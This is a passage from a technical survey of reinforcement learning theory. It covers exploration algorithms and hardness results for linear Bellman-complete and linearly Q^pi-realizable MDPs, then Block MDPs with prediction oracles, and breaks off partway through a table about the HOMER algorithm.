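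$$\nu = \min_h\ \min_{\|\theta\|=1}\ \max_\pi\ \left|\langle\theta,\bar\phi_{\pi,h}\rangle\right|.$$

FRANCIS learns one step of the episode at a time. To explore step h, it uses an artificial reward $\langle\xi,\phi_h(s,a)\rangle$ at that step and zero reward at earlier steps. It draws ξ from a normal distribution that is wide in directions with little data. Value iteration on the data from earlier steps then finds a policy that collects this reward, and FRANCIS plays the policy once before drawing a new ξ. Like an exploration bonus, the artificial reward leads the learner to unfamiliar features, but it is linear, so completeness applies. The final data set is enough to find a near-optimal policy for any linear reward with bounded weights, even one chosen after exploration ends, a property known as reward-free exploration.

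The guarantee holds only if the allowed loss ε is at most about $\nu/\sqrt d$. Suppose each state-action pair has its own feature, d is 100, and no policy reaches a certain state more than once in a million episodes on average. Then ν is at most 10⁻⁶, so ε must be at most about 10⁻⁷. A learner could safely ignore such a state if its rewards were of ordinary size, but FRANCIS would need on the order of 10¹⁴ episodes or more. Zanette and colleagues left removing this assumption to future work.

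### Bonuses made of linear functions

Golowich and Moitra removed the reachability assumption for MDPs with few actions. Their algorithm, PSDP-UCB, uses bonuses whose backup is linear. By completeness, the function $\max_a\langle w,\phi(s,a)\rangle$ has a linear backup for every w, and so do sums, differences and averages of such functions. They therefore average over random weights:

$$F(s) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim N(0,\Lambda^{-1})}\left[\max_a\langle w,\phi(s,a)\rangle\right]$$

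Here Λ is the matrix that LSVI-UCB uses to record the directions it has seen, so w tends to be large in unfamiliar directions. In the example with X, Y and Z, if w has variance 1, this bonus is about 0.80 in all three states, and both first actions get the same backup. The bonus is zero if all actions in a state have the same features, but then it doesn't matter which action the learner takes.

The bonuses must also stay small. The bonus at each step has to outweigh the regression error there, which grows with the bonuses at later steps. If this multiplied the bonus by 10 at each step, it would reach 10³⁰ over 30 steps. LSVI-UCB prevents such growth with its cap, so Golowich and Moitra built a cap out of linear maxima:

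$$F(s;u,v) = \max_a\langle u,\phi(s,a)\rangle + \max_a\langle v,\phi(s,a)\rangle - \max_a\langle u+v,\phi(s,a)\rangle$$

With two actions, let Δ be the difference between their feature vectors. The formula then reduces to

$$F(s;u,v) = \tfrac12\Big(|\langle u,\Delta\rangle| + |\langle v,\Delta\rangle| - |\langle u+v,\Delta\rangle|\Big).$$

This is the smaller of |⟨u, Δ⟩| and |⟨v, Δ⟩| if ⟨u, Δ⟩ and ⟨v, Δ⟩ have opposite signs, and zero otherwise. Golowich and Moitra choose u as a large multiple of an unexplored direction and v as a well-explored one, and add up the results for ±u and ±v. The sum is twice the smaller of |⟨u, Δ⟩| and |⟨v, Δ⟩|, so it stops growing once the multiple is large enough. The final term is a moderate multiple of the random-weight bonus.

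With more actions, the right u and v depend on the state, but the bonus has to use the same random directions in every state. The features in a state with A actions span up to A dimensions, so a random direction comes within a small distance η of the right one with probability roughly $\eta^A$, and the bonus must be larger by a factor of roughly $\eta^{-A}$. The number of episodes and the running time are therefore both $(HdA/\varepsilon)^{O(A)}$, which is polynomial only if A is constant. Global optimism needs only polynomially many episodes for any number of actions. Golowich and Moitra knew of no other learning problem where a natural algorithm for two actions fails to extend to more actions in this way.

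PSDP-UCB also assumes that any weights that produce moderate predictions have moderate length. Wu and colleagues show that this assumption can fail even if the transition probabilities are linear in the features. In their example, the starting state has a feature vector of length √p and a value close to 1 − p. If p is one in a million, the feature vector has length 0.001, so the weights must have length about 1,000. Rescaling the features would help in this simple case, but Wu and colleagues see no general way to do it.

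### Noise only where there are no data

Wu and colleagues allow any number of actions and place no bound on the length of the weights, but they assume deterministic transitions. Starting states and rewards may still be random.

Their algorithm explores by adding random noise to the fitted weights, which keeps the estimates linear. In earlier methods of this kind the noise has to outweigh the regression errors, so it can grow exponentially with the horizon, like the bonuses. With deterministic transitions, each state-action pair has a single next state, so the fit to the next state's estimated value contains no randomness. By completeness, a linear function matches these values exactly, and the fit is right for every feature vector in the span of the data, meaning every weighted sum of vectors seen so far. The algorithm adds this noise only in directions perpendicular to the span. (It estimates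 the rewards separately and adds ordinary noise to them.)

The noise in the new directions can be exponentially large without doing harm, because it affects an episode only if the learner meets a feature vector outside the span, and each such vector adds a dimension to it. This can happen at most d times per step, or 300 times in total with 10 features and a horizon of 30. Wen and Van Roy's optimistic constraint propagation uses a similar counting argument but requires exact rewards.

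The algorithm's weakness is its regression step, where the fitted weights must keep $|\langle\theta,\phi(s,a)\rangle|$ below a limit for every state-action pair, including pairs the learner has never seen. To enforce this, the algorithm needs a subroutine that maximizes $\langle\theta,\phi(s,a)\rangle$ over all states and actions, whereas LSVI-UCB searches only the actions in a given state. The larger search is NP-hard in general if the states are bit strings and the features include products of two bits.

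### Finding every direction exactly

In 2026, Mhammedi and colleagues gave an algorithm that does not need this subroutine. They also assume deterministic transitions, with random starting states and rewards. Their algorithm only has to find the best action in a given state for given weights, which it can do by trying every action if there are finitely many.

Their starting point is the barycentric spanner. To estimate a linear function from noisy data, a learner needs data in well-separated directions. If it has data only on the feature vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), its estimate for (0, 1) is 100 times the difference between two measurements, which also multiplies their errors by 100. A C-barycentric spanner of a set of d-dimensional vectors consists of d members of the set such that every member is a weighted sum of them with coefficients between −C and C. Choosing the d vectors that maximize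 the absolute value of the determinant of the matrix they form gives a spanner with C = 1. Swapping in another member cannot increase this value, so by Cramer's rule every coefficient lies between −1 and 1.

Here the set contains the average feature vectors that policies can produce at step h. To build the spanner, the learner must find the policy whose average features extend furthest in a given direction, then estimate those features by playing the policy. Both the search and the estimate have errors, so the spanner may miss directions in which the features are small. These gaps can grow at later steps, so the learner cannot ignore them.

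Mhammedi and colleagues therefore first identify the subspace $S_h$ that contains almost all reachable feature vectors at step h. They do this for one step after another:

1. Start with a subspace that contains only the zero vector.
2. Choose perpendicular directions that span everything outside the current subspace. For each direction θ, plan one policy that maximizes $\langle\theta,\phi_h(s,a)\rangle$ at step h and one that minimizes it.
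3. Play each of these policies many times and count how often its feature vector at step h lies outside the subspace.
4. If this happens too often for one of them, keep that policy, add a direction it reaches to the subspace, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The subspace can grow at most d times. Step 2 plans by value iteration on data from the policies kept at earlier steps. Because the learner chose the reward and the transitions are deterministic, the regression has no noise and is exact for feature vectors in the span of the data. The planned policy is therefore optimal from every starting state except a few rare ones, not just on average.

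This makes the stopping rule reliable. If some policy leaves the subspace from a given starting state, its feature vector has a positive or negative component along one of the directions θ. The policy that maximizes or minimizes this component, respectively, has a component at least as large in magnitude, so it also leaves the subspace. Therefore, if none of the planned policies leaves the subspace often, no policy does.

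In step 4, the new direction must be one that future data will cover. Among n + 1 random vectors from the same distribution, at most d can lie outside the span of the others, because such vectors are linearly independent. The last one therefore lies outside the span of the first n with probability at most d/(n + 1). With d = 10 features and n = 1,000 samples, this probability is below 1%, however short the vectors are.

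### Estimating rewards before values

After finding the subspace, the algorithm can plan accurately enough to compute a barycentric spanner with coefficients between −2 and 2, up to a small error. It plays the d spanner policies at each step and uses regression to estimate the weights of the average reward. Any policy's average reward at that step is nearly a weighted sum of the spanner policies' average rewards, so the estimates are accurate for every policy.

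The algorithm then treats the estimated rewards as exact and plans once more with value iteration. As in the exploration phase, there is no noise. The resulting policy is nearly optimal for the estimated rewards and therefore for the real ones.

Because of this order, large Q-weights do no harm. For example, a feature of 0.001 and a true value of 1 require a weight of 1,000. Ridge regression, the usual method for noisy data, penalizes large weights. With 100 samples and a penalty of 1, it returns a weight of about 0.1 and predicts a value of about 0.0001. Least squares without a penalty finds the weight of 1,000 exactly if the data have no noise. Mhammedi and colleagues use ridge regression only for the immediate rewards, whose weights they assume to have length at most √d. A state-action pair with a feature vector of length 0.001 then has an expected reward of at most 0.001√d, so the penalty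 causes little error.

### Random transitions and many actions

The table compares the four algorithms. The numbers of episodes are for rewards between 0 and 1 and ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Transitions | Actions | Further requirement | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANCIS | random | any number | every feature direction reachable | $d^3H^5/\varepsilon^2$ |
| PSDP-UCB | random | few | bounded weights for all values | $(HdA/\varepsilon)^{O(A)}$ |
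| Wu and colleagues | deterministic | any number | search over all states and actions | $d^4H^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | deterministic | any number | bounded weights for rewards | polynomial |

The polynomial in the last row is large. With the settings in the proof, estimating the average features takes on the order of $d^7H^9/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. For 10 features, 30 steps and ε = 0.1, that is about 10²² episodes, compared with about 3 × 10¹⁰ for the algorithm of Wu and colleagues.

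It is still unknown whether polynomial time is enough when transitions are random, there are many actions and some directions are hard to reach. Mhammedi and colleagues described the question as open in July 2026, and no later algorithm seems to settle it. With random transitions, the next state's value varies from sample to sample, so the regressions are no longer exact and their errors can grow again.

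Golowich and Moitra asked for either a faster algorithm or a lower bound, and Mhammedi and colleagues cite no hardness proof. Such a proof could build an MDP from a formula, as Kane and colleagues did for their hard environments, but the MDP would need random transitions, because otherwise the 2026 algorithm would solve it and thus the formula. The number of actions would also have to grow with the formula, unless the weights were very large, because PSDP-UCB is fast when the number of actions is constant.

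## Linear values for every policy: fast algorithms and a hardness result

Linear Bellman completeness restricts the backup of every linear function, including functions that are not the values of any policy. Linear $Q^\pi$ realizability restricts only the values of actual policies. For every policy π and step h, there must be a weight vector $\theta_h^\pi$ such that, for all states s and actions a,

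$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = \langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h^\pi\rangle.$$

The learner knows the features φ, and the weights depend on the policy. Every linear MDP satisfies the condition, because the expected value of the next state is linear in the features under any policy. The condition also covers the optimal policy, so Q* is linear too.

The assumption suits policy iteration, which estimates the Q-function of the current policy and then switches to the action with the highest estimate in each state. To estimate $Q^\pi(s,a)$, a learner can take action $a$ in state $s$, follow $\pi$ to the end of the episode and add up the rewards. This sum equals $Q^\pi(s,a)$ on average, so least squares recovers the weights from enough such sums. Value iteration, by contrast, fits its weights to estimated next-state values, so it needs completeness.

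### How the condition differs from completeness

Adding features never breaks $Q^\pi$ realizability, because the new features can have weight 0. Ke and colleagues see this as a practical advantage over completeness, since choosing exactly the right features is infeasible in modern systems, which use networks with billions of parameters.

Their example with three states shows that $Q^\pi$ realizability does not imply completeness. Both actions in s₁ have the features (1, 0, 0). The first leads to s₂, whose only action has the features (0, 1, 0), and the second leads to s₃, whose only action has the features (0, 0, 1). Suppose the first action in s₁ and the action in s₃ give a reward of 1, and the other two give 0. Both actions in s₁ are then worth 1 under every policy, so all values are linear in the features. But these actions have identical features and different immediate rewards, so the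 rewards are not linear and the MDP is not complete.

Completeness does not imply $Q^\pi$ realizability either. In the earlier example with states A and B, the first-step actions have features 1 and 2, and the second-step actions have features 1 and −1 in A and 2 and −2 in B. Suppose each second-step reward equals the action's feature. The MDP is still complete, but a policy that takes the first action in A and the second in B earns 1 after going left to A and −2 after going right to B. No single weight maps the features 1 and 2 to these values.

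### Fast algorithms with a simulator

In 2020, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz gave a polynomial-time algorithm that uses a generative model. The lecture notes *Planning under $q^*$ realizability* describe it as a fairly simple adaptation of policy iteration. It needs an optimal experimental design, which is a small set of state-action pairs whose features represent all the others well.

Reset access is also enough. Yin and colleagues proved this in *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021), and *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in $q^\pi$-realizable MDPs* (2022) gave another algorithm for the same setting. Before these algorithms store a measurement for a state-action pair, they play from it several times to check whether the following states are well explored. If they meet an unfamiliar state, they restart from it and explore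 it first. A learner with only episodic access cannot do this, because it may never see the same state twice.

### Which states make the problem non-linear

*Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and Szepesvári, 2023) gave the first algorithm for this setting that needs only episodic access and polynomially many samples. The algorithm relies on a close connection between these MDPs and linear MDPs.

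Suppose two policies π and π′ differ only in one state x, where π takes an action worth Δ more than the action of π′. For any pair (s, a) at an earlier step,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^{\pi'}(s,a) = \Delta\cdot P_\pi(x\mid s,a),$$

where the last factor is the probability of reaching x from (s, a) under π. The left-hand side is a difference of two linear functions. The probability of reaching x is therefore also linear in the features, with weights $(\theta^\pi-\theta^{\pi'})/\Delta$, much as in a linear MDP. The argument breaks down only when Δ is close to zero, because the weights then become enormous.

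Weisz and colleagues define the range of a state as the largest difference the choice of action there can make under any policy. They prove that if no state has a small range, the MDP is linear. States with a small range can have non-linear transitions, but the choice of action in them hardly matters. A learner can therefore skip them by taking a fixed action until it reaches a state with a larger range, and count everything in between as one step. The resulting MDP is linear. In the example with three states, skipping s₂ and s₃ leaves a single state with two actions that have the same features and the same total reward.

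The learner does not know the ranges, since they depend on the weights of all policies. For each step, the SkippyEleanor algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains all these weight vectors. It guesses which states to skip, chooses the most optimistic weights for the remaining MDP, plays the resulting policy and checks the predictions against the data. Each failed check gives a direction in which the ellipsoid can shrink. Checks can fail at most about d times per step, up to logarithmic factors.

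SkippyEleanor finds a policy within ε of the optimum after on the order of $H^{11}d^7/\varepsilon^2$ steps of interaction. For 10 features, a horizon of 30 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10²⁵ steps. The larger obstacle to running it is the search in each round, because the guess about which states to skip changes the regression targets in a highly non-linear way. Weisz and colleagues considered building on LSVI-UCB instead of ELEANOR, but this search would remain. They did not find a fast approximation that keeps errors from growing exponentially with the horizon. They left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists or whether a reduction from satisfiability could rule one out.

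*Sample and Oracle Efficient Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Linearly-Realizable Value Functions* (Mhammedi, 2025) replaces this search with calls to a subroutine for cost-sensitive classification. In that problem, each example has a cost for every possible label, and the goal is to find the classifier with the lowest total cost. The algorithm needs polynomially many episodes and calls. The subroutine is fast if the number of features is constant, but Ke and colleagues point out that the classification problem may be NP-hard in the worst case.

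The table shows what is known for each kind of access.

| Access | Transitions | Polynomially many samples | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model | random | yes | yes |
| Reset access | random | yes | yes |
| Episodic access | random | yes | open |
| Episodic access | deterministic | yes | yes |

### Frozen Policy Iteration

The last row shows Frozen Policy Iteration, a 2026 algorithm by Ke and colleagues that allows random starting states and rewards. The main difficulty is that policy iteration keeps changing the policy, so a sum of rewards measured under an old policy may not match the value of the new one. With a simulator, the learner could return to the same state-action pair and measure again.

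Frozen Policy Iteration plays each episode as follows:

1. In each state, test whether the stored data cover every action. They cover a pair if $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi}\le\varepsilon$, where Σ is the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the pairs stored for this step, plus λ times the identity matrix.
2. If the data do not cover some action, take that action. Otherwise, take the action with the highest estimated value.
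3. After the episode, find the last step at which the learner took an uncovered action. Store this one state-action pair together with the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, and discard the rest of the episode.

The quantity in step 1 is the same square root that LSVI-UCB uses as a bonus.

Suppose an episode has 30 steps and the last uncovered action came at step 12. The sum of rewards from step 12 onwards then measures this action followed by 18 greedy choices in well-explored states. The algorithm discards the sum from step 5 because it also includes the uncovered action at step 12, which may have been a mistake that the learner will not repeat.

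The stored sum stays correct only if the 18 greedy choices never change. The algorithm therefore estimates the values in a state using only the first k samples stored for that step, where k is the smallest number that covers all the state's actions. Later samples do not affect this estimate, so the greedy action in that state never changes. Because transitions are deterministic, the same 18 states follow the stored pair under every later policy. The sum therefore remains an unbiased measurement of the current policy's Q-value, and least squares can combine samples from many different episodes.

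### Why the frozen policy is good enough

$Q^\pi$ realizability keeps freezing from doing harm when the optimal policy passes through states that the learner has not explored. Suppose the optimal policy leads from a covered pair to an unexplored state x. After each stored pair for that step, the learner visited only well-explored states, so none of the stored sums involves x. Changing the action in x therefore leaves the values of all stored pairs unchanged. The features of the covered pair are nearly a weighted sum of the stored pairs' features, so its value hardly changes either. The actions in x must then have almost the same value, which makes x a small-range state like those that SkippyEleanor skips, but Frozen Policy Iteration does not need to identify it.

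For covered pairs, the estimates are off by at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{dH}$, and the policy loses at most about $2H$ times this error. Keeping the loss below a target $\varepsilon'$ therefore requires $\varepsilon$ of about $\varepsilon'/(H\sqrt{dH})$. The algorithm stores on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples per step, which comes to $d^2H^4/\varepsilon'^2$ over all $H$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. Whenever an episode starts in a state with an uncovered action, the algorithm stores a new sample. In all other episodes, its policy is within $\varepsilon'$ of the optimum. For 10 features, 30 steps and $\varepsilon' = 0.1$, this bound allows about eight billion episodes with a larger loss.

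If the features represent the Q-values with error up to κ, the guarantee holds only for losses above a constant times $\sqrt d\,H\kappa$. According to *Planning under $q^*$ realizability*, efficient planners cannot avoid amplifying such errors by a factor polynomial in the number of features, even with a simulator.

A second version of the algorithm bounds the regret, the total reward lost while learning. It keeps separate data for accuracy levels 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. At each level, it explores only actions that the coarser estimates show to be nearly as good as the best one. Its regret over T episodes is on the order of

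$$\sqrt{d^2H^6T} = dH^3\sqrt T,$$

up to logarithmic factors. For H = 1, the problem is a linear bandit, and $d\sqrt T$ is the best possible regret. For longer horizons, the bound may be far from optimal. With 10 features and 30 steps, it guarantees an average loss below 0.1 only after about 7 × 10¹² episodes. Ke and colleagues attribute the extra factors of H to exploring at several accuracy levels while keeping the optimal action at each. The running time of this version grows with the square of the number of episodes.

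### Experiments on two control tasks

Ke and colleagues tested the first version on CartPole and InvertedPendulum, two simulated tasks in which the learner balances a pole on a moving cart. Both have deterministic dynamics and random starting positions. The features came from tile coding, which divides the continuous state space into a grid, with four tiles per dimension. For InvertedPendulum, they also reduced the continuous range of forces to four actions and limited episodes to 60 steps.

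They compared the algorithm with a version that does not freeze the policy and instead estimates Q-values from all the data stored for a step. Freezing gave better learning curves over five random seeds. This supports the idea behind the algorithm, but the experiment does not test the theorem closely. Tile coding generally makes the values only approximately linear. They also set ε = 1 and λ = 0.001, so if each state-action pair had its own feature, a single visit would cover it. To save memory, they kept only the last 20 versions of the matrix Σ for each step, whereas full freezing requires all of them.

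### What random transitions change

If transitions are random, one episode shows only one possible continuation from a state-action pair. Others may lead through unexplored states, where the policy will still change, which would make the stored sum out of date. Ke and colleagues leave this case open, and no later algorithm for episodic access seems to settle it.

*Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for learning from a fixed dataset in general MDPs with linear $Q^\pi$, without requiring completeness. Results of this kind generally assume the data already cover the relevant states, so they do not show how to explore.

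### When only some policies have linear values

When every policy has linear values, a learner with a generative model can be fast. Karimi and Tan studied a weaker assumption, partial $q^\pi$ realizability, which requires linear values only for the policies in a given set Π. They proved that doing nearly as well as the best policy in Π is then hard, even with a generative model.

In their first result, the policies in Π are greedy. Each has a weight vector θ′ and takes the action that maximizes ⟨φ′(s, a), θ′⟩, where φ′ is a feature map separate from the features φ that represent the values. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm always comes within 0.05 of the best policy in Π.

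The proof is a reduction from MAX-3SAT, the problem of finding an assignment that satisfies as many clauses of a formula as possible. A random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 7/8 of the maximum.

Here the learner fills in an empty assignment, whereas in the environment $M_\varphi$ of Kane and colleagues it repairs a complete one. At step h, it sets the variable x_h to true or false, and at the end it receives the fraction of satisfied clauses as its reward. Karimi and Tan illustrate this with the two-clause formula "(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃)". The resulting tree has 15 states, eight of them at the end. Two of the eight assignments satisfy only one clause and earn 1/2, and the others earn 1.

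The second feature map φ′(s, a) has a 1 in position h if the action is "true", a −1 there if it is "false", and zeros elsewhere. A greedy policy therefore sets each variable according to the sign of one entry of θ′ and ignores the earlier choices. Each assignment corresponds to one such policy.

The features φ(s, a) contain the number of clauses satisfied after the action and a count for each clause that could still be undecided, all divided by the total number of clauses. In the example, suppose the learner has set x₁ to true and now sets x₂ to false. The first clause is then satisfied and only "not x₃" remains of the second, so the features record one satisfied clause and one remaining clause "not x₃".

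The weight for satisfied clauses is 1. The weight for a remaining clause is 1 if the policy's later choices satisfy it and 0 otherwise. A policy that sets x₃ to true gives "not x₃" a weight of 0, so the value is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. If the policy sets x₃ to false, the weight is 1 and so is the value. The number of features d grows like n³ for n variables, from 27 features for three variables to about 1.3 million for 100.

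If the formula is satisfiable, the best policy in Π has value 1. A policy within 0.05 of it satisfies at least 95% of the clauses, which is more than 7/8. By Håstad's theorem, no fast learner can therefore exist unless P = NP. The difficulty is computational, because the features of the two actions at the start already reveal every clause, and a learner with unlimited computing power could work out the best assignment without playing.

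The second result concerns softmax policies, which choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{\langle\phi'(s,a),\theta'\rangle}$. In this environment, such a policy sets each variable to true with a fixed probability, independently of the others. The same features still work, but the weight of a remaining clause is now the probability that later choices satisfy it. Karimi and Tan start from formulas in which each variable appears in only a few clauses. Under rETH, solving these takes time exponential in n, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Since d grows like n³, they conclude that no randomized algorithm succeeds in time much below $\exp(d^{1/3})$, again up to logarithmic factors.

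Karimi and Tan published this bound in October 2025, a year before the 3-SAT algorithms of OpenAI and Anthropic refuted rETH. Like the exponential bounds of Kane and colleagues, it now needs a weaker assumption. If, for some κ between 0 and 1, randomized algorithms need time $2^{n^\kappa}$ to solve 3-SAT formulas with $n$ variables and $O(n)$ clauses, the bound becomes about $\exp(d^{\kappa/3})$. The NP-hardness of the greedy case does not depend on rETH.

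### Why policy iteration fails here

Policy iteration requires the policies it produces to have linear values, which the weaker assumption does not guarantee. When the learner improves a policy from Π, the new policy may choose x₂ according to the value of x₁, and then its Q-function need not be linear. In the formula "(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃)", for example, either value of x₁ satisfies one clause and leaves "x₂ or x₃", so both first actions have the same features. A policy that copies x₁ to x₂ and sets x₃ to false earns 1 if x₁ is true and 1/2 if it is false, and no weight vector can represent both values. Under full realizability, this policy's values would also have to be linear.

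Karimi and Tan describe their assumption as lying between linear $Q^\pi$ for all policies and linear Q*. This is true only if Π contains a policy that is optimal in every state. In their environment, the best policy in Π is optimal from the start but may not be optimal after a wrong choice, so Q* need not be linear. If Q* were always linear, Wen and Van Roy's optimistic constraint propagation would solve the environment in polynomial time, because transitions and rewards are deterministic.

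The proof also relies on the two feature maps being separate. A learner that fits Q-values with φ and acts greedily also uses φ for its policies, and in this environment such policies take the remaining clauses into account. Karimi and Tan leave open whether the problem is still hard when φ′ and φ are the same.

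## Rich observations: Block MDPs and learning with prediction subroutines

In a linear MDP, the learner knows the features of every state-action pair in advance, but a robot that steers by camera does not. It receives images, almost never the same one twice, and has to work out which differences between them matter. The Block MDP is the standard model of this problem.

### Six rooms and many images

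Suppose a robot moves through a small building. Each episode starts in the hall, where turning left leads to the kitchen and turning right to the study. From the kitchen, left leads to the garden and right to the cellar. From the study, left leads to the balcony and right to the cellar. The robot sees only a camera image of the room it is in, and the image varies with the light and the camera angle.

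This building is a Block MDP with six latent states. The MDP on these states, called the latent MDP, is small and simple. In latent state s, the environment draws an image x from a distribution q(x | s). Block MDPs assume that no image can come from two different latent states, so a function φ*, the decoder, maps every image to its room. If a blurred image could show either the garden or the balcony, the environment would be partially observed. Each image also depends only on the current latent state, so a lamp that stays on from one image to the next has to be part of the latent state.

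If the robot knew φ*, it could replace each image with a room and solve a six-state problem. But it knows only a class Φ of candidate decoders that contains φ*, such as all possible settings of the weights in a small neural network. The robot needs images of a room to learn to recognize it, but it may have to recognize the earlier rooms to reach it.

Little data is enough in principle. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics*, give the number of episodes that OLIVE needs as on the order of

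$$\frac{A^2H^3S^3\log|\Phi|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for S latent states, A actions, horizon H and an allowed loss of ε. The number of possible images does not appear. For the building, with 2³⁰⁰ candidate decoders and ε = 0.1, this is about 500 million episodes. The running time, however, is polynomial in |Φ| itself, not in its logarithm.

Some decoder classes allow much faster methods. In 2023, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi gave an algorithm for decoders that are decision trees. Suppose an image has 100 black or white pixels, and the decoder checks three of them, choosing each one based on the colors of the previous ones. There are on the order of 10²⁰ ways to choose the pixels and assign rooms to the eight possible outcomes. But each outcome is a condition on three pixels, such as "pixel 5 is black, pixel 40 is white and pixel 77 is black", and there are only about 1.3 million such conditions.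 If each pair of a condition and an action becomes a feature, the environment is a linear MDP and the learner does not have to search through the trees. Only eight of the conditions matter, so the learner also needs little data. For general decision trees, the algorithm uses a number of samples polynomial in the size of the tree and runs in quasi-polynomial time.

### Treating prediction as a subroutine

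Most decoder classes have no such shortcut. Even supervised learning from labelled examples seems to be hard in the worst case for neural networks, although in practice gradient descent usually finds networks that predict well. Theorists therefore separate the difficulty of prediction from the rest of the reinforcement learning problem. They assume that the learner can call a subroutine, the oracle, that solves a specified prediction or optimization problem over Φ, and they treat each call as taking little time. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if everything else it does takes polynomial time.

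An oracle does not reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019) point out in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* that a program can always implement the oracle by searching the whole class. The oracle only guides algorithm design towards steps that a neural network could carry out.

The approach worked well in online learning, where a learner makes decisions one after another on changing data. The natural oracle there solves the same problem with all the data given at once. Any online learner must be able to do this anyway, so the assumption adds almost nothing. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, almost every new algorithm for Block MDPs assumed a different oracle. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, therefore ask what the weakest sufficient oracles are.

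The simplest candidate is one-context regression. The learner receives independent pairs of an image x and a label y, which is 0 or 1. For example, y could record whether the robot found a working power socket. The probability that y = 1 depends only on the room φ*(x) and equals f(φ*(x)), where f and φ* are unknown. The learner must predict this probability with small mean squared error. It can use any function to do so and does not have to identify a decoder in Φ.

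### Why a learner must be able to predict

Any algorithm that learns to act in Block MDPs can also solve one-context regression, by the following reduction. Suppose we have labelled images and want a mean squared error of at most 0.01. We build a one-step environment in which the agent sees an image and guesses the probability that its label is 1. The agent has nine actions, which are the guesses 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1. The reward for guess a is 1 − (a − y)².

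Each episode uses up one labelled image. We show x to the agent, wait for its guess and then calculate the reward from y. The distribution of the reward depends only on the room and the guess, so this is a Block MDP with the same decoder. If the true probability in a room is f, the average reward there is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(a-y)^2\right] = 1 - f(1-f) - (a-f)^2.$$

The agent cannot influence the term f(1 − f), which is the variance of the label, so it earns the most on average by choosing the guess closest to f. If f is 0.7 in the kitchen, the best guess is 6/8, which gives an average reward of 0.7875.

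The closest guess is always within 1/16 of f, so the best policy has a mean squared error of at most 1/256, or about 0.004. A policy within 0.005 of the best reward then has an error below 0.01. We can predict the label of a new image by running this policy on it and using its guess. A fast algorithm for Block MDPs with decoder class Φ would therefore give a fast algorithm for one-context regression over Φ.

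This already proves a computational-statistical gap if LPN is hard. Let each image be a string of 100 random bits, and let the latent state be the sum, modulo 2, of a secret subset of them. There are 2¹⁰⁰ candidate decoders. If the label equals the latent state 90% of the time, each labelled image is a noisy linear equation, as in LPN, and about 1,000 of them determine the secret. Given a predictor with error below 0.01, an algorithm can find the secret quickly. Flipping a bit of the image switches the true probability that the label is 1 between 0.1 and 0.9 if the bit belongs to the subset, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The predictor is on the wrong side of 1/2 for at most about 6% of images, so a few dozen random images per bit are enough to tell whether the bit belongs.

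In this example, however, the difficulty is entirely in prediction. Golowich and colleagues note that for horizon one, acting and one-context regression are computationally equivalent. An agent can try actions at random, use regression to predict each action's reward, and choose the best. With longer horizons, the agent also has to reach the states from which it needs data.

### Policy covers

Algorithms for Block MDPs usually solve the exploration problem first, without any reward. Their goal is a policy cover, a small set Ψ of policies that together reach every latent state about as often as possible. In the definition of Misra and colleagues, every latent state s must satisfy

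$$\max_{\pi\in\Psi}\mathbb{P}_\pi(s)\ \ge\ \alpha\,\max_{\pi}\mathbb{P}_\pi(s),$$

where $\mathbb{P}_\pi(s)$ is the probability that policy π reaches s, and α is a constant such as 1/2. In the building, the three policies "left, left", "right, left" and "left, right" cover the garden, the balcony and the cellar.

Once the learner has a policy cover, which takes a stronger subroutine to construct, one-context regression is enough to maximize any reward that depends on the room and the action. Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP) does this by working backwards from the last step. At step h, the learner plays a random policy from the cover up to that step, takes a random action, and then follows the actions it has already learned for the later steps. The average total reward from step h onwards depends only on the room and the random action, so regression can predict it from the image.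 The learner then chooses the action with the highest prediction and moves back one step.

### HOMER: telling real transitions from false ones

Misra and colleagues gave an algorithm called HOMER that builds policy covers for one step after another. Given covers for the earlier steps, it constructs the cover for step h as follows:

1. Play a random policy from the cover for step h − 1 and then a random action. Record the image x, the action a and the next image x′. Repeat this to obtain a second, independent transition.
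2. Toss a coin. On heads, store the first transition unchanged, with the label 1. On tails, replace its next image with the one from the second transition and store the result with the label 0.
3. Train a predictor to distinguish the real transitions from the mismatched ones. The predictor may use x and x′ only through two functions that sort images into at most N groups.
4. For each group of next images, use PSDP to train a policy that reaches it at step h, with a reward of 1 for images in the group and 0 for all others. These N policies form the cover for step h.

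The best possible predictor follows from Bayes' rule. For a given x and a, the next image x′ appears in a real transition with probability $T(s'\mid s,a)\,q(x'\mid s')$, where s = φ*(x), s′ = φ*(x′) and T gives the transition probabilities of the latent MDP. It appears in a mismatched one with probability $\rho(s')\,q(x'\mid s')$, where ρ(s′) is the share of the data in which the next room is s′. Real and mismatched transitions are equally common, so the probability that a transition is real is

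$$f(x,a,x') = \frac{T(s'\mid s,a)}{T(s'\mid s,a)+\rho(s')}.$$

The factor q(x′ | s′) cancels, so the predictor only has to identify that an image shows the garden, not estimate how likely that particular image is.

When the learner explores step 2 in the building, it reaches the kitchen and the study equally often. The next room is then the garden a quarter of the time, the balcony a quarter of the time, and the cellar half the time. The table shows the best predictor's output.

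| Room and action at step 2 | Next image: garden | Next image: balcony | Next image: cellar |
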